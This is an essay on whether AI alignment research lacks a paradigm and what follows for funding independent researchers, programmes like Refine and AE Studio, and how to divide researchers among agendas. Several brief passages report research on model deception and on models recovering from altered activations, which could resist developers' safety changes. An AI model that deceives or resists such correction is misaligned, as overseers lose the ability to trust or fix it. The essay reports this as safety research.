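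TsviBT wanted a single word for fields without a good and relevant paradigm, arguing that they form a natural group and that this affects how to do research in them and how to build them up. Someone asked in reply whether the word covers every field that lacks a good paradigm or means something more.

The proposed meaning turns a description into an evaluation. The five tests can show whether interpretability researchers share a paradigm, but not whether it is a good one. Judging that requires saying what the paradigm should be good for and predicting whether it will succeed.

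The verdict may well be right, and Tan shows that someone can give reasons for it. But Kuhn's account of early science no longer supports it. That account is about fields without *any* shared paradigm, and fields with a disappointing one need not behave the same way. The remedies differ too. Researchers with no shared standards could start by agreeing on what would count as success, while those with a bad paradigm need to show where it fails and find something better. (Sharkey told Shai that he wasn't sure whether the question had much bearing on what anyone should do.)

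### Which version of the claim survives?

The defensible version of the claim is about alignment as a whole. The field's main groups have no problem that they all consider important, accept as solved, and use as a model for further work. The most obvious candidate is training language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers rely on this method and many researchers have built on it, but MIRI thinks it leaves the central problem unsolved.

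This version uses the criterion that the first critic found in Kuhn, and it doesn't depend on the rest of Kuhn's theory. It also makes sense for an engineering project, which needs an agreed test of whether what it builds works. It is compatible with the possibility that interpretability, or some other specialty, may have its own paradigm. It doesn't imply that alignment's concepts are confused, that present methods will fail, or that a paradigm is coming. A single result that both Soares and Bau accepted as solving an important problem, and then built on, would be strong evidence against this version.

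## How has the claim been used to fund conceptual and independent research?

Some people argue that if alignment has no paradigm, someone has to find one, so funders should support researchers who choose their own direction. John Wentworth made the clearest case in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for people who want to live on research grants, as he did. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year.

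### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth wrote that in alignment "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems." He argued that finding those frames is therefore a central part of the job, and that it needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of existing organisations and senior researchers. Independent researchers can decide from scratch what the key problems are and which tools to use on them. He therefore thought the field suited independent research unusually well, and he encouraged people with promising ideas to apply for grants.

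Wentworth used "independent" to mean either self-employed or pursuing one's own agenda. He pointed out that some self-employed researchers follow a mentor's agenda, so they are independent only in the first sense. His argument is about the second sense, which can also apply to a tenured professor. He also complained that academics learn to exaggerate how their research will help the world, but that objection to universities would apply just as well in a field with a paradigm.

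He advised people to use knowledge that others in the field lacked. He had drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory in his own work. An applicant who knew only programming and some machine learning, and read the same blogs as everyone else, would probably have an idea that someone had already tried.

Wentworth acknowledged that independent researchers would have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, a drawback he illustrated with Kuhn's account of optics before Newton. He thought these explanations would eventually help the field form a paradigm, and would help the researchers get funding in the meantime.

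### How to get a grant

Wentworth considered the Long-Term Future Fund the best source of money for this kind of work. He summarised how Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought about applicants, while warning that the fund had not endorsed his account. Someone who wanted a grant for alignment research usually needed one of three things:

1. an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, which was rare;
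2. a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, which meant the existing alignment research community;
3. public writing that showed the same understanding and strategy, such as posts and comments on LessWrong.

He expected most newcomers to rely on the third.

Wentworth advised grant applicants to develop a strategy by asking themselves what the most important problems in alignment were and how they were going to solve them. He took the approach from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were. Hamming then asked which important problems they were working on, and later why they were working on things that weren't important and weren't likely to lead to anything important. Wentworth guessed that a large majority of applicants who could answer his questions clearly got grants, because many applicants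 had no idea how their work would help.

In a field without agreed problems, however, people will answer Hamming's question differently. A clear answer shows that an applicant has thought about the subject, but not that they have chosen the right problem. In the discussion below the guide, Wentworth described comparing views with an application assessor. They disagreed about what mattered most in alignment and would probably have ranked the applications very differently, but they expected to agree about which ones deserved any money. There was enough money for an assessor to fund a project based on a view they thought was plausible but probably wrong.

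### What the fund paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers used the word "pre-paradigmatic" at least once when explaining a grant. The fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, lists $80,000 for Logan Strohl to develop a way of investigating confusing questions through patient observation. Habryka wrote that Strohl hoped to help researchers in "AI alignment and related pre-paradigmatic fields". He thought the project would very probably produce little of value, but had some chance of helping many researchers. In his experience, people often found the open problems too big and ill-defined to make progress on, and had trouble using one another's contributions, so he thought the field needed better ways to approach such problems more than it needed extra people.

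Most of the other grants for conceptual research depended more on the applicant's record or references. In the same report, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI and a guest manager of the fund, recommended $35,000 for Wentworth to test whether the abstractions people use are natural enough that trained AI systems would learn similar ones. Hubinger found the project exciting but would have supported it even if he hadn't, because he thought researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure". Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

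The Long-Term Future Fund's earlier report, *November 2020* (2020), describes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy for work on a mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment. Habryka had not fully understood her agenda, so he relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and several independent researchers. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising in the field.

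The same report includes a grant of up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo to do a PhD at Cambridge on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and AGI. His application didn't use the word "preparadigmatic", but it made a similar claim, that the field's foundations were "still in flux". As evidence, he said that many safety researchers thought inner alignment (making a trained system actually adopt the goal that its training rewards) was the hardest problem, yet the field had had no term for it until very recently. Asya Bergal, the manager who wrote up the grant, agreed with his reasons. The grant paid for a place at a university, which shows that conceptual research doesn't have to be independent.

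Adam Gleave, another manager, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought people found it hard to be productive in isolation. He still recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who wanted to formalise what it means for a system to be goal-directed. Gleave was reassured that Shimi already had a PhD, was being mentored by Hubinger for about an hour a week, and wanted to join an organisation eventually. The two largest grants in that round were $250,000 for a PhD student and $200,000 for a new laboratory at Cambridge.

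The fund relies on references, but if Wentworth is right that the field needs people who reject its existing frames, the researchers who hold those frames may not be the best judges of such people. Alexander Turner's grants show that a project could still be funded when an evaluator doubted it. Turner was trying to formalise how an AI system could avoid unwanted side effects. In 2019 Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he supported a $30,000 grant because researchers he trusted were excited about it. By September 2020 he was still sceptical, but more open to the approach. He also thought it was generally better to fund a promising idea that many people doubted than one everyone already liked, because someone else would probably pursue the popular idea anyway. Even so, Turner needed support from established researchers, and someone whose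 idea appealed to none of them would have had a harder time getting funded.

### Where the money is now

These grants were small compared with the money for AI safety as a whole. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) shows funding from the main philanthropic sources rising by about $13 million a year on average. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. The *Overview* later estimated AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million, with $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $4 million (less than 4 per cent) from the Long-Term Future Fund.

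The fund had been busier shortly before. Its managers reported that it had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over sixteen months, an average of about $37,000, and had accepted 37 per cent of applications (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* that many other funders had entered the field since 2017 and that the managers had other valuable things to do. He also said that grants to individuals were among those that could be legally complex for the charity that housed the fund.

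EA Funds, which ran the fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund still accepts applications from individuals and usually gives less than $150,000. It expects people who have become rich through AI to give a great deal of new philanthropic money, and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it, whereas Wentworth thought the field lacked the right frames. A funder who wants more organisations will look for founders who can hire people and run projects, and these may not be the people most likely to have new ideas about what alignment is.

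Individuals can still apply elsewhere. Most of the old fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, is for its existing applicants and similar projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform. Manifund lets chosen experts decide which projects to fund, and its *Where regrantors give* records $5.1 million in 331 grants, an average of about $15,000. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the "biggest funder in the space by far" and says it usually finds grants through its own research. This probably makes it harder for an unknown researcher with an unfamiliar idea to get its money.

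Governments have become another source of funding. In *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies risks from advanced AI, promised over £15 million for alignment research from a fund it leads. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The AI Security Institute reports that the first round funded about 60 projects. If that round awarded the full £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000, more than ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average in 2022 and 2023.

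The Alignment Project does fund theory. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the project's priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, and economic and game theory. These are mature subjects, so the project is mostly inviting people to apply established methods to alignment rather than start again from its foundations. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the AI Security Institute assessed them on criteria including feasibility and actionability, which a researcher still looking for the right question would struggle to meet.

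None of these totals shows what share of the money goes to theory, but the two Long-Term Future Fund reports allow a rough count for that fund. Kosoy's and Ngo's grants came to about half of the $505,000 in the November 2020 report. The grants to Strohl, Wentworth, Shimi and Turner came to about an eighth of the money in the May 2021 report. In such small rounds, a few decisions could change the share that much.

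### Does a missing paradigm call for independent researchers?

The lack of a paradigm is a good reason to fund exploration, because a funder that supports only existing approaches may miss the right one. But it doesn't follow that self-employed researchers with small grants, writing on a forum, are the most likely to produce a paradigm.

The writers on optics whom Kuhn described were highly independent, yet they never agreed on a common view. Wentworth used them only to warn newcomers about the drawbacks of working in a preparadigmatic field, but they are also evidence against his remedy. Soares later complained that capable alignment researchers kept starting in new directions instead of combining their efforts. If he was right, grants that reward people for having their own frames could add schools to the field without bringing it closer to a shared solution.

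Some famous scientists worked outside research institutions. Franklin was a printer when he began his electrical experiments, and Einstein was working in a patent office when he published special relativity. But neither was isolated. Peter Collinson, a merchant in London, sent Franklin equipment and passed his letters on to the Royal Society. In a later forum discussion about recruiting physicists to alignment, one commenter noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, though many may have been personal. The commenter also noted that Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician friend, helped Einstein with general relativity.

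These scientists also did not have to justify their work to a grantmaker every few months. Another commenter in that discussion said Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times. Shimi's grant covered one year, and one of Wentworth's covered six months. A fund can renew such grants, but it has to decide whether to do so long before ten years are up.

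The same commenter doubted that effective altruism was recruiting many people suited to preparadigmatic science. Such people need to be creative, judge for themselves what makes sense, connect details to the larger picture, and stay confused for a long time without giving up. They also need the drive to work for years without results to show. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, a series of essays on reasoning, had recruited more effectively than most other efforts, and advised against simply putting physicists in a room and hoping for progress. The person who had suggested recruiting physicists replied that they were useful mainly because they knew a lot of applied mathematics, which lets people borrow tools from other problems.

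Someone else objected that the examples were all successes. Many people may have been just as obsessed as Einstein but about the wrong thing, and nobody remembers them. So a funder could select for all these qualities and still get mostly failures. The recruitment worry could still be right, though, and Wentworth had raised a related one in his guide. He thought effective altruism had recruited mostly undergraduates, who hadn't had time to learn the broad range of technical subjects that much alignment research requires. Refine, a 2022 incubator for conceptual alignment research, was one attempt to find suitable people deliberately.

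The fund's criteria also poorly suit the kind of researcher the commenter describes. Someone who works for years without visible results has no posts to show and may have no trusted referee. The fund's three routes would favour people who can explain unfinished ideas well, which is a useful but different ability. Forum writing also gets a less reliable response than the guide might suggest. One independent researcher warned newcomers that many people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum prefer particular problems and styles of research, so a good new idea may attract little interest. Wentworth himself said that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, and advised people to ask for feedback directly.

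Daniel Eth, a guest manager of the fund, described further risks in the May 2021 report when he recommended a third grant for Tegan McCaslin's independent research on AI forecasting. Independent researchers can drift away from a field's real concerns, receive too little feedback, and find few readers even when their work is good. He thought McCaslin had avoided drifting, but that her work had received less attention than it deserved. These risks may be greater without a paradigm, because researchers have no agreed problems or standards to check their work against.

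### What the funded researchers produced

There seems to be no systematic comparison of independent alignment researchers with similar people at universities or companies. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that the fund explicitly estimated the cost-effectiveness of only 5 to 20 per cent of grants, according to a 2023 discussion of the fund. So most of the evidence comes from what the managers wrote when they considered renewing grants.

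Wentworth did well by this measure. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) lists his first grant, $30,000 for a theory of abstraction. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported another $50,000 grant for six months of general research, which they referred to a private funder because such open-ended work might fall outside what a charity could support. They also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for an apprenticeship with Wentworth in solving "problems-we-don't-understand". Habryka considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in alignment. This shows that Wentworth had impressed other researchers, including several at MIRI, but not that researchers in other schools had accepted his results.

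The managers were less sure about Joe Collman, who was studying how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes his third grant, for $35,000. Collman had found a new problem with debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. However, Gleave would usually expect a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research may not produce results quickly, but said he would give more weight to concrete output next time.

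Lee Sharkey, another of the fund's grantees, later had more influence on what people in the field did. In November 2020 the fund gave him $44,668 to spend the year before his PhD studying ways to monitor what happens inside AI systems while they run. He later helped introduce sparse dictionary learning, which was for a time the approach interpretability researchers invested in most. The grant may not have caused this, since Sharkey already had relevant training in neural systems and was about to start a PhD anyway. He also worked on something other people could test by experiment, in a field he says was never preparadigmatic.

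## Should a field without a paradigm pursue many agendas or few?

A field that doesn't know which of its approaches will work has a reason to try many of them. But it has a limited number of researchers, so each new agenda takes people away from the others. The better choice depends mostly on how many people an agenda needs before it has a good chance of success.

Adam Shimi, then at the London alignment company Conjecture, argued for many agendas in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought no existing approach looked sufficient, especially if advanced AI was coming soon, but he expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", wrong in ways that later researchers could learn from. He also argued from the history of science that answers to hard problems often come from evidence gathered through many different approaches, rather than from a lone genius. He concluded that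 alignment needed far more people attacking the problem from different angles.

### Refine

Shimi saw three obstacles. Most programmes for new conceptual researchers relied on established researchers as mentors, so newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions along with their knowledge. Many people also thought they had to know all the previous literature, or master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning, before they could contribute. Anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

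Shimi's answer was Refine, a three-month paid programme funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. It ran from August to October 2022 with five participants, whom Shimi chose for their resourcefulness and unusual ideas more than for their knowledge of alignment. They spent the first two weeks studying the history of science and how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and failings of each with Shimi, then dropped or developed it. Shimi, a generalist, mentored them himself to avoid steering them towards anyone's agenda. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Hubinger, agreed to look at some of the results at the end.

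Shimi had wanted Refine to produce researchers with their own radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he reported that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

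This is weak evidence against the idea behind Refine, because if each participant had a 10 per cent chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would still fail 59 per cent of the time. One commenter thought Shimi's standard was harsh, because even a well-run programme would rarely produce a new direction and three months was clearly too short.

Shimi blamed Refine's design. He had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist sites, so he attracted similar people and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have started with a broad tour of existing research and made participants look for holes in it. The tour is hard to reconcile with his original model, in which learning the field from its established researchers was part of the problem. A programme like Refine has to teach people enough to make their ideas relevant without teaching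 them to think like everyone else in the field.

He did not plan another round. He praised SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and said its organisers were open to some of his ideas. More recently, AFFINE held a retreat in a similar spirit, where participants tutored one another and focused on "frame-finding" and the deepest difficulties of alignment.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

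AE Studio started as a software consultancy that invested its profits in brain–computer interfaces. It hoped that these would eventually make people capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. When it began to expect advanced AI sooner, it started working on alignment directly.

When it announced this change, AE Studio argued that the "still-probably-preparadigmatic" state of alignment meant that researchers had properly explored only a small fraction of the many possible directions. In its view, the main agendas might have reached a local maximum, like a climber on top of a small hill who has to go down before going any higher. AE Studio therefore wanted to try many approaches, choosing plausible ideas that few people were working on.

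It supported this with a simple calculation. If there are n neglected approaches, and each independently has a probability p of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 approaches has an independent 1 per cent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is about 63 per cent. With 1,000 approaches it is over 99 per cent, though someone still has to make the crucial approach work. AE Studio's first list had ten ideas, so on the same assumption the chance that it included a crucial one was about 10 per cent.

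The ideas ranged from using brain signals to train AI systems to lobbying the government to fund alignment research. The first was to find out how human brains produce empathy and other social behaviour and build something similar into AI. It led to *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), an attempt to make models represent themselves and others more similarly. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one referring to the model itself and the other to someone else, and trained models to reduce the difference between the internal activations that the two prompts produced. They trained three language models five times each and tested every version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to reveal deception. Deceptive answers became much rarer, and all of the training took about 65 minutes. But success in one short scenario doesn't show that a more capable model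 would be honest when it had more to gain from lying.

A later project, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, studied whether language models can recover when someone alters their activations partway through an answer. A model with this ability might resist both an attacker's interference and a developer's attempt to make it safer, because it can't distinguish between the two. According to AE Studio, the AI Security Institute is funding further work on this through the Alignment Project.

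The company has also worked with Anthropic on training a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as how to make viruses or carry out cyberattacks, stays in separate modules that developers can remove before release. In a press release that August, AE Studio (2026) reported that one model trained this way performed as well as several models trained separately, and that simulated attackers failed to train the knowledge back in. It also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had cited the work as a promising way to make openly released models safer.

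By 2026 the programme had led to publications, outside funding and an influential collaborator. This shows that a small group can get attention for ideas outside the main agendas, but not that any of these ideas solves a problem that the main agendas had failed to solve. The modular training was not on the original list, and it mainly addresses what people might do with a model rather than what goals the model might pursue. AE Studio now also makes a different case on its website, where it says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before AGI. That would be a reason to look for alternatives even if the field had a paradigm.

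### Why a rational community might split up

Philosophers of science had studied the same choice long before. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists who each choose the best approach might together do a poor job. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. Each has a better chance of finding it with X-rays than by guessing and building models, so they all use X-rays. In his story only the models would have worked, so the chemists still have not found the structure.

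Kitcher also gave the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was large enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence they had didn't justify believing the theory. A community can benefit when some members work on an approach that everyone agrees is less likely to succeed.

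The following illustration adapts his model, with invented numbers. One hundred alignment researchers can work on agenda A, which has a 0.6 probability of being right, or agenda B, which has a 0.4 probability. Exactly one of them is right. If n people work on the right agenda, they succeed with probability 1 − exp(−n/k), so each extra person helps a little less than the one before. The number k measures how many people an agenda needs, because k people working on the right agenda have a 63 per cent chance of success. If n people choose A and the rest choose B, the overall chance of success is

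0.6 × (1 − exp(−n/k)) + 0.4 × (1 − exp(−(100 − n)/k))

| | k = 30 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on A | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 50 on each | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Best split | 0.81 (56 on A, 44 on B) | 0.24 (91 on A, 9 on B) |

When k is 30, fifty people can nearly exhaust an agenda. Another fifty would add little to A, the likelier agenda, and would do much more good working on the other one in case A is wrong. When k is 200, even a hundred people are too few to exhaust an agenda, so each person is still useful on A. An even split beats putting everyone on A when k is below about 123, and putting everyone on A is best when k is above about 247.

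Wrongly putting everyone on A lowers the chance of success much more than wrongly splitting researchers evenly. If k is 30, putting everyone on A lowers it by 23 percentage points compared with an even split, whereas if k is 200, an even split lowers it by less than 2 points compared with putting everyone on A. People who have no idea how many researchers an agenda needs should therefore split them evenly, at least if returns diminish in this way.

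Nobody assigns alignment researchers to agendas, however, and Kitcher wondered how a community could reach a good division without anyone in charge. He suggested that ambition might produce one. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to win it. Some people will then switch to the less promising agenda because it has fewer competitors. In the example with k = 30, they would stop switching with 67 people on A and 33 on B, for a 0.80 chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

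But Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A field without shared standards can't rely on this. If other schools won't accept a solution, researchers get no credit for working on a neglected agenda, and they may do better by choosing one that funders and senior colleagues already like. Ordinary ambition may therefore be least likely to produce a division of labour in the fields that most need one.

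### How long should the diversity last?

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods, one of which succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In each round, every scientist made 1,000 attempts with whichever method they thought was better, and learned the results of some of the other scientists.

Each scientist's estimate of a method's success rate started at α/(α + β), with α and β chosen at random for each scientist and each method. After s successes in n attempts, the estimate became (α + s)/(α + β + n). A scientist working alone can easily get stuck. Suppose one method works 80 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, but the scientist starts out believing that the first works only 25 per cent of the time. If their estimate for the second is right, they will keep using it and never find out that the first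 is better.

Groups can get stuck in the same way. When everyone in Zollman's simulations saw everyone else's results, a run of unlucky results could lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have brought them back. Groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results were more likely to agree on the better method, because some members kept using it for longer. Making the scientists very stubborn had the same effect, and such groups did better when everyone saw all the results. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, the group often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that diversity is valuable only if it lasts until there is enough evidence to choose and then ends.

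Other philosophers later reran such simulations with different settings and found that the advantage of sharing less information often disappeared. The benefit of temporary diversity held up better across models.

Zollman's historical example has also been criticized. Most peptic ulcers are caused by a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, but for decades doctors blamed them mainly on stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, because his stain did not show *H. pylori* well. On the usual account, his study led nearly everyone to abandon the bacterial theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers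 had already largely abandoned the theory. They had failed to replicate early work, which had focused on the wrong bacteria, while treatments that reduced acid seemed to help. The case still shows a field giving up on a correct idea too soon, but Radomski and colleagues argue that it doesn't show that scientists shared too much information.

Refine resembled one of Zollman's less connected groups, since Shimi kept participants at a distance from established researchers' agendas while they developed their own. But the second half of Zollman's lesson is harder to apply to alignment. His scientists disagreed about which method was better, but they all counted successes in the same way, so evidence could eventually lead them to agree. Alignment researchers often have no common measure of success, and diversity can last a long time without one, as it did among the optical schools before Newton.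 A funder who supports many agendas therefore also needs a way to decide when to stop supporting an agenda, preferably one that the agenda's supporters accept in advance.

### The case for fewer agendas

One reason to concentrate on a few agendas is that there may be little time. After running Refine, Shimi came to doubt that creating new researchers with new agendas was the right goal, because it left the hard question of what exactly people need to do to solve alignment to the next generation. In Conjecture's account of the programme, he said this might be right for a problem with longer timelines, where the benefits have time to compound. He allowed that it might also make sense with short timelines for someone with no ideas of their own. But he had a plan for tackling the question himself and preferred to work on that.

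In the illustration, the best way to divide researchers depends on how much time they have. Suppose the right agenda needs 300 person-years of work for a 63 per cent chance of success. That takes 30 people if they have ten years, so k is 30. If they have only eighteen months, it takes 200 people, so k is 200. With less than about two and a half years, putting everyone on A beats an even split. This assumes that A can succeed, though. Shimi had earlier cited short timelines as a reason for *more* variety, because he thought the existing approaches would not be enough. Someone who agrees with him would give A a much lower probability, and concentrating on it would then be a mistake however little time there was.

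Critical mass provides a stronger argument. In the illustration, the first person to join an agenda adds the most, but some kinds of research achieve almost nothing until a large enough group has the equipment and skills it needs. Kitcher considered this possibility too. If an agenda reaches its full potential with m people, n people working on the right one succeed with probability

3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³

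as long as n is less than m. This rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If m is 200, ten people on the right agenda have less than a 1 per cent chance of success. Putting all hundred researchers on A then gives a 0.30 chance overall, and an even split gives only 0.16. If m is 50, on the other hand, an even split is certain to succeed, while putting everyone on A gives 0.6.

The need for a critical mass also makes it harder for a neglected agenda to get started. One person who leaves a popular agenda for an unpopular one trades a decent chance of success for almost none. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory, whose director can move several people at once. AE Studio can do this with its employees, whereas Refine expected each participant to start an agenda alone.

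Alignment research probably includes both work that a few people can do and work that needs a larger team. Conceptual research often needs only one person and perhaps a collaborator or two, and if Soares is right that its leaders don't speed one another up, little is lost by letting them pursue different ideas. Experiments on large models need engineers, computing power and shared software, so a project may need a substantial team to do anything useful. A field could reasonably have many small conceptual agendas and only a few large experimental ones.

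A third argument for fewer agendas is that they may be less diverse than they look. AE Studio's calculation treats the approaches as independent, as AE Studio acknowledged. But all 100 might rely on the same assumption, for instance that behaviour in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. If that assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each approach has a 2 per cent chance of being crucial if it is, each approach still has a 1 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one is crucial falls from 63 to 43 per cent, and adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption cannot raise it above 50. If the assumption has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each approach has a 10 per cent chance of being crucial if it is, the chance that at least one is crucial is about 10 per cent.

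This is an argument against measuring diversity by the number of agendas, not against diversity itself. In the last case, dropping ninety of the hundred approaches would lower the chance of success only to about 6.5 per cent, and would free most of the researchers to work on something that doesn't depend on the assumption. Shimi's complaint about mentors was similar, since people who learn to see the problem the same way can produce many agendas that all fail together.

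### How many people work on each agenda?

Judging whether alignment is too concentrated requires knowing how many people work on each agenda and which assumptions the agendas share. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, part of an agenda-by-agenda review of the field, estimates that AE Studio's programme has the equivalent of 15 full-time workers. The programme pursues several ideas, but if all 15 worked on a single correct one, the first formula would give them a 39 per cent chance of success with k = 30 and a 7 per cent chance with k = 200.

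That figure covers only one programme, so it can't show the distribution of the whole field. Surveys like the one by Berg and colleagues give only indirect evidence, because they record which agendas researchers favour, and many researchers work on whatever employers will pay for, whether or not they favour it.

Headcounts also depend on where one draws the boundaries between agendas. Shallow Review calls AE Studio's approach "agenda-agnostic" and says it looks for methods that improve alignment and capabilities together. Self-other overlap, modular training and the study of how models resist interference could count as one agenda, because the same company pursues them, or as three, because they rely on different ideas. Counting them as three is more useful for deciding where to add people.

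### Confident forecasts

People also use the lack of a paradigm to argue against confident forecasts. If researchers don't agree on what the problem is or what would solve it, they can hardly know that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or be safe. The illustration supports this somewhat. Even when the probabilities of A and B are known exactly, an even split succeeds 81 per cent of the time if k is 30 and 22 per cent if k is 200. In a real field, nobody knows k, the probabilities, or whether either agenda is right.

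The reply is that not knowing how to do something can itself be a reason to expect failure. Someone with one chance to guess a safe's four-digit code, and no information about it, should be 99.99 per cent confident of failing. Pessimists such as MIRI think alignment is like this, because they expect that only a small fraction of the possible goals for a superintelligent system would be good for people, and that there will be no second attempt.

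The reply works only if few of the possible approaches would succeed and people get few tries. Someone who doesn't know the code to the safe would still open it eventually with unlimited attempts, and would probably open it on the first try if most codes worked. Optimists dispute both conditions. They expect training to push systems towards acceptable behaviour, and they expect mistakes in weaker systems to give developers a chance to learn. Someone who is very confident in either direction therefore needs evidence about how many approaches would succeed and how many attempts there will be.

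## Does the claim excuse slow progress and shield work from evaluation?

The claim can do both, because someone who says that a field has no agreed standards can also say that nobody can judge their work. Showing that alignment researchers have used the claim this way is harder. MIRI is the best case to examine, because it does the kind of research that the label "preparadigmatic" fits best, and a major funder once tried to evaluate that research in detail.

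### The charge

In 2022 the alignment researcher from outside effective altruism, who had seen the label "preparadigmatic" almost only on the forums, suggested that funding helped make it popular there. Several managers of effective altruist funds had said they wanted to support preparadigmatic research. He thought this gave the researchers they paid a strong incentive to keep their work preparadigmatic indefinitely.

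He thought forum readers created a similar incentive through their votes. By his account, in many forum posts, including some of his own, people picked a framework and used it to design an alignment mechanism. These posts seldom got many votes, while posts about the lack of a paradigm or about somebody's first steps with a new one got a lot. According to a comment in another discussion, people can do preparadigmatic research either by criticizing someone else's framework or by proposing a useful one of their own, and forum readers reward the criticism much more.

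He was most critical of people who reject every existing paradigm as fundamentally flawed. He argued that this leaves them no need to read other people's research or examine the policy proposals that might follow from it. He added that a community that cares about its size and funding has reasons to avoid policy, since concrete proposals might divide it politically and upset wealthy donors.

He called this a working thesis and gave no figures, and he had a stake in it because he had written some of the neglected posts. A post about the state of the whole field also interests more readers than one about a technical mechanism, so it would get more votes even if everyone wanted the field to mature. The evidence about funders is mixed. The Long-Term Future Fund called alignment pre-paradigmatic when it explained Logan Strohl's grant, but that grant was about 5 per cent of the round, and one of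 the fund's managers warned Joe Collman that he would give more weight to concrete output next time. The part about policy fits MIRI badly today, because MIRI rejects more of the field's current approaches than almost anyone and now mainly asks governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

Researchers could test the claim about readers by taking a random sample of forum posts and having people who hadn't seen the votes sort them into results within a framework, criticism of frameworks and general discussion. They could then compare votes across the three categories for posts of similar length by similarly well-known authors. To test the claim about funders, they could compare how often funders renewed grants for people who kept developing one framework and for people who kept starting again.

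### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate MIRI's research before deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy found this especially difficult because MIRI's priorities were unusual and its work often fell outside any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the right background to judge it.

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. One was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews.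 The logical induction result was still confidential and had not been written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

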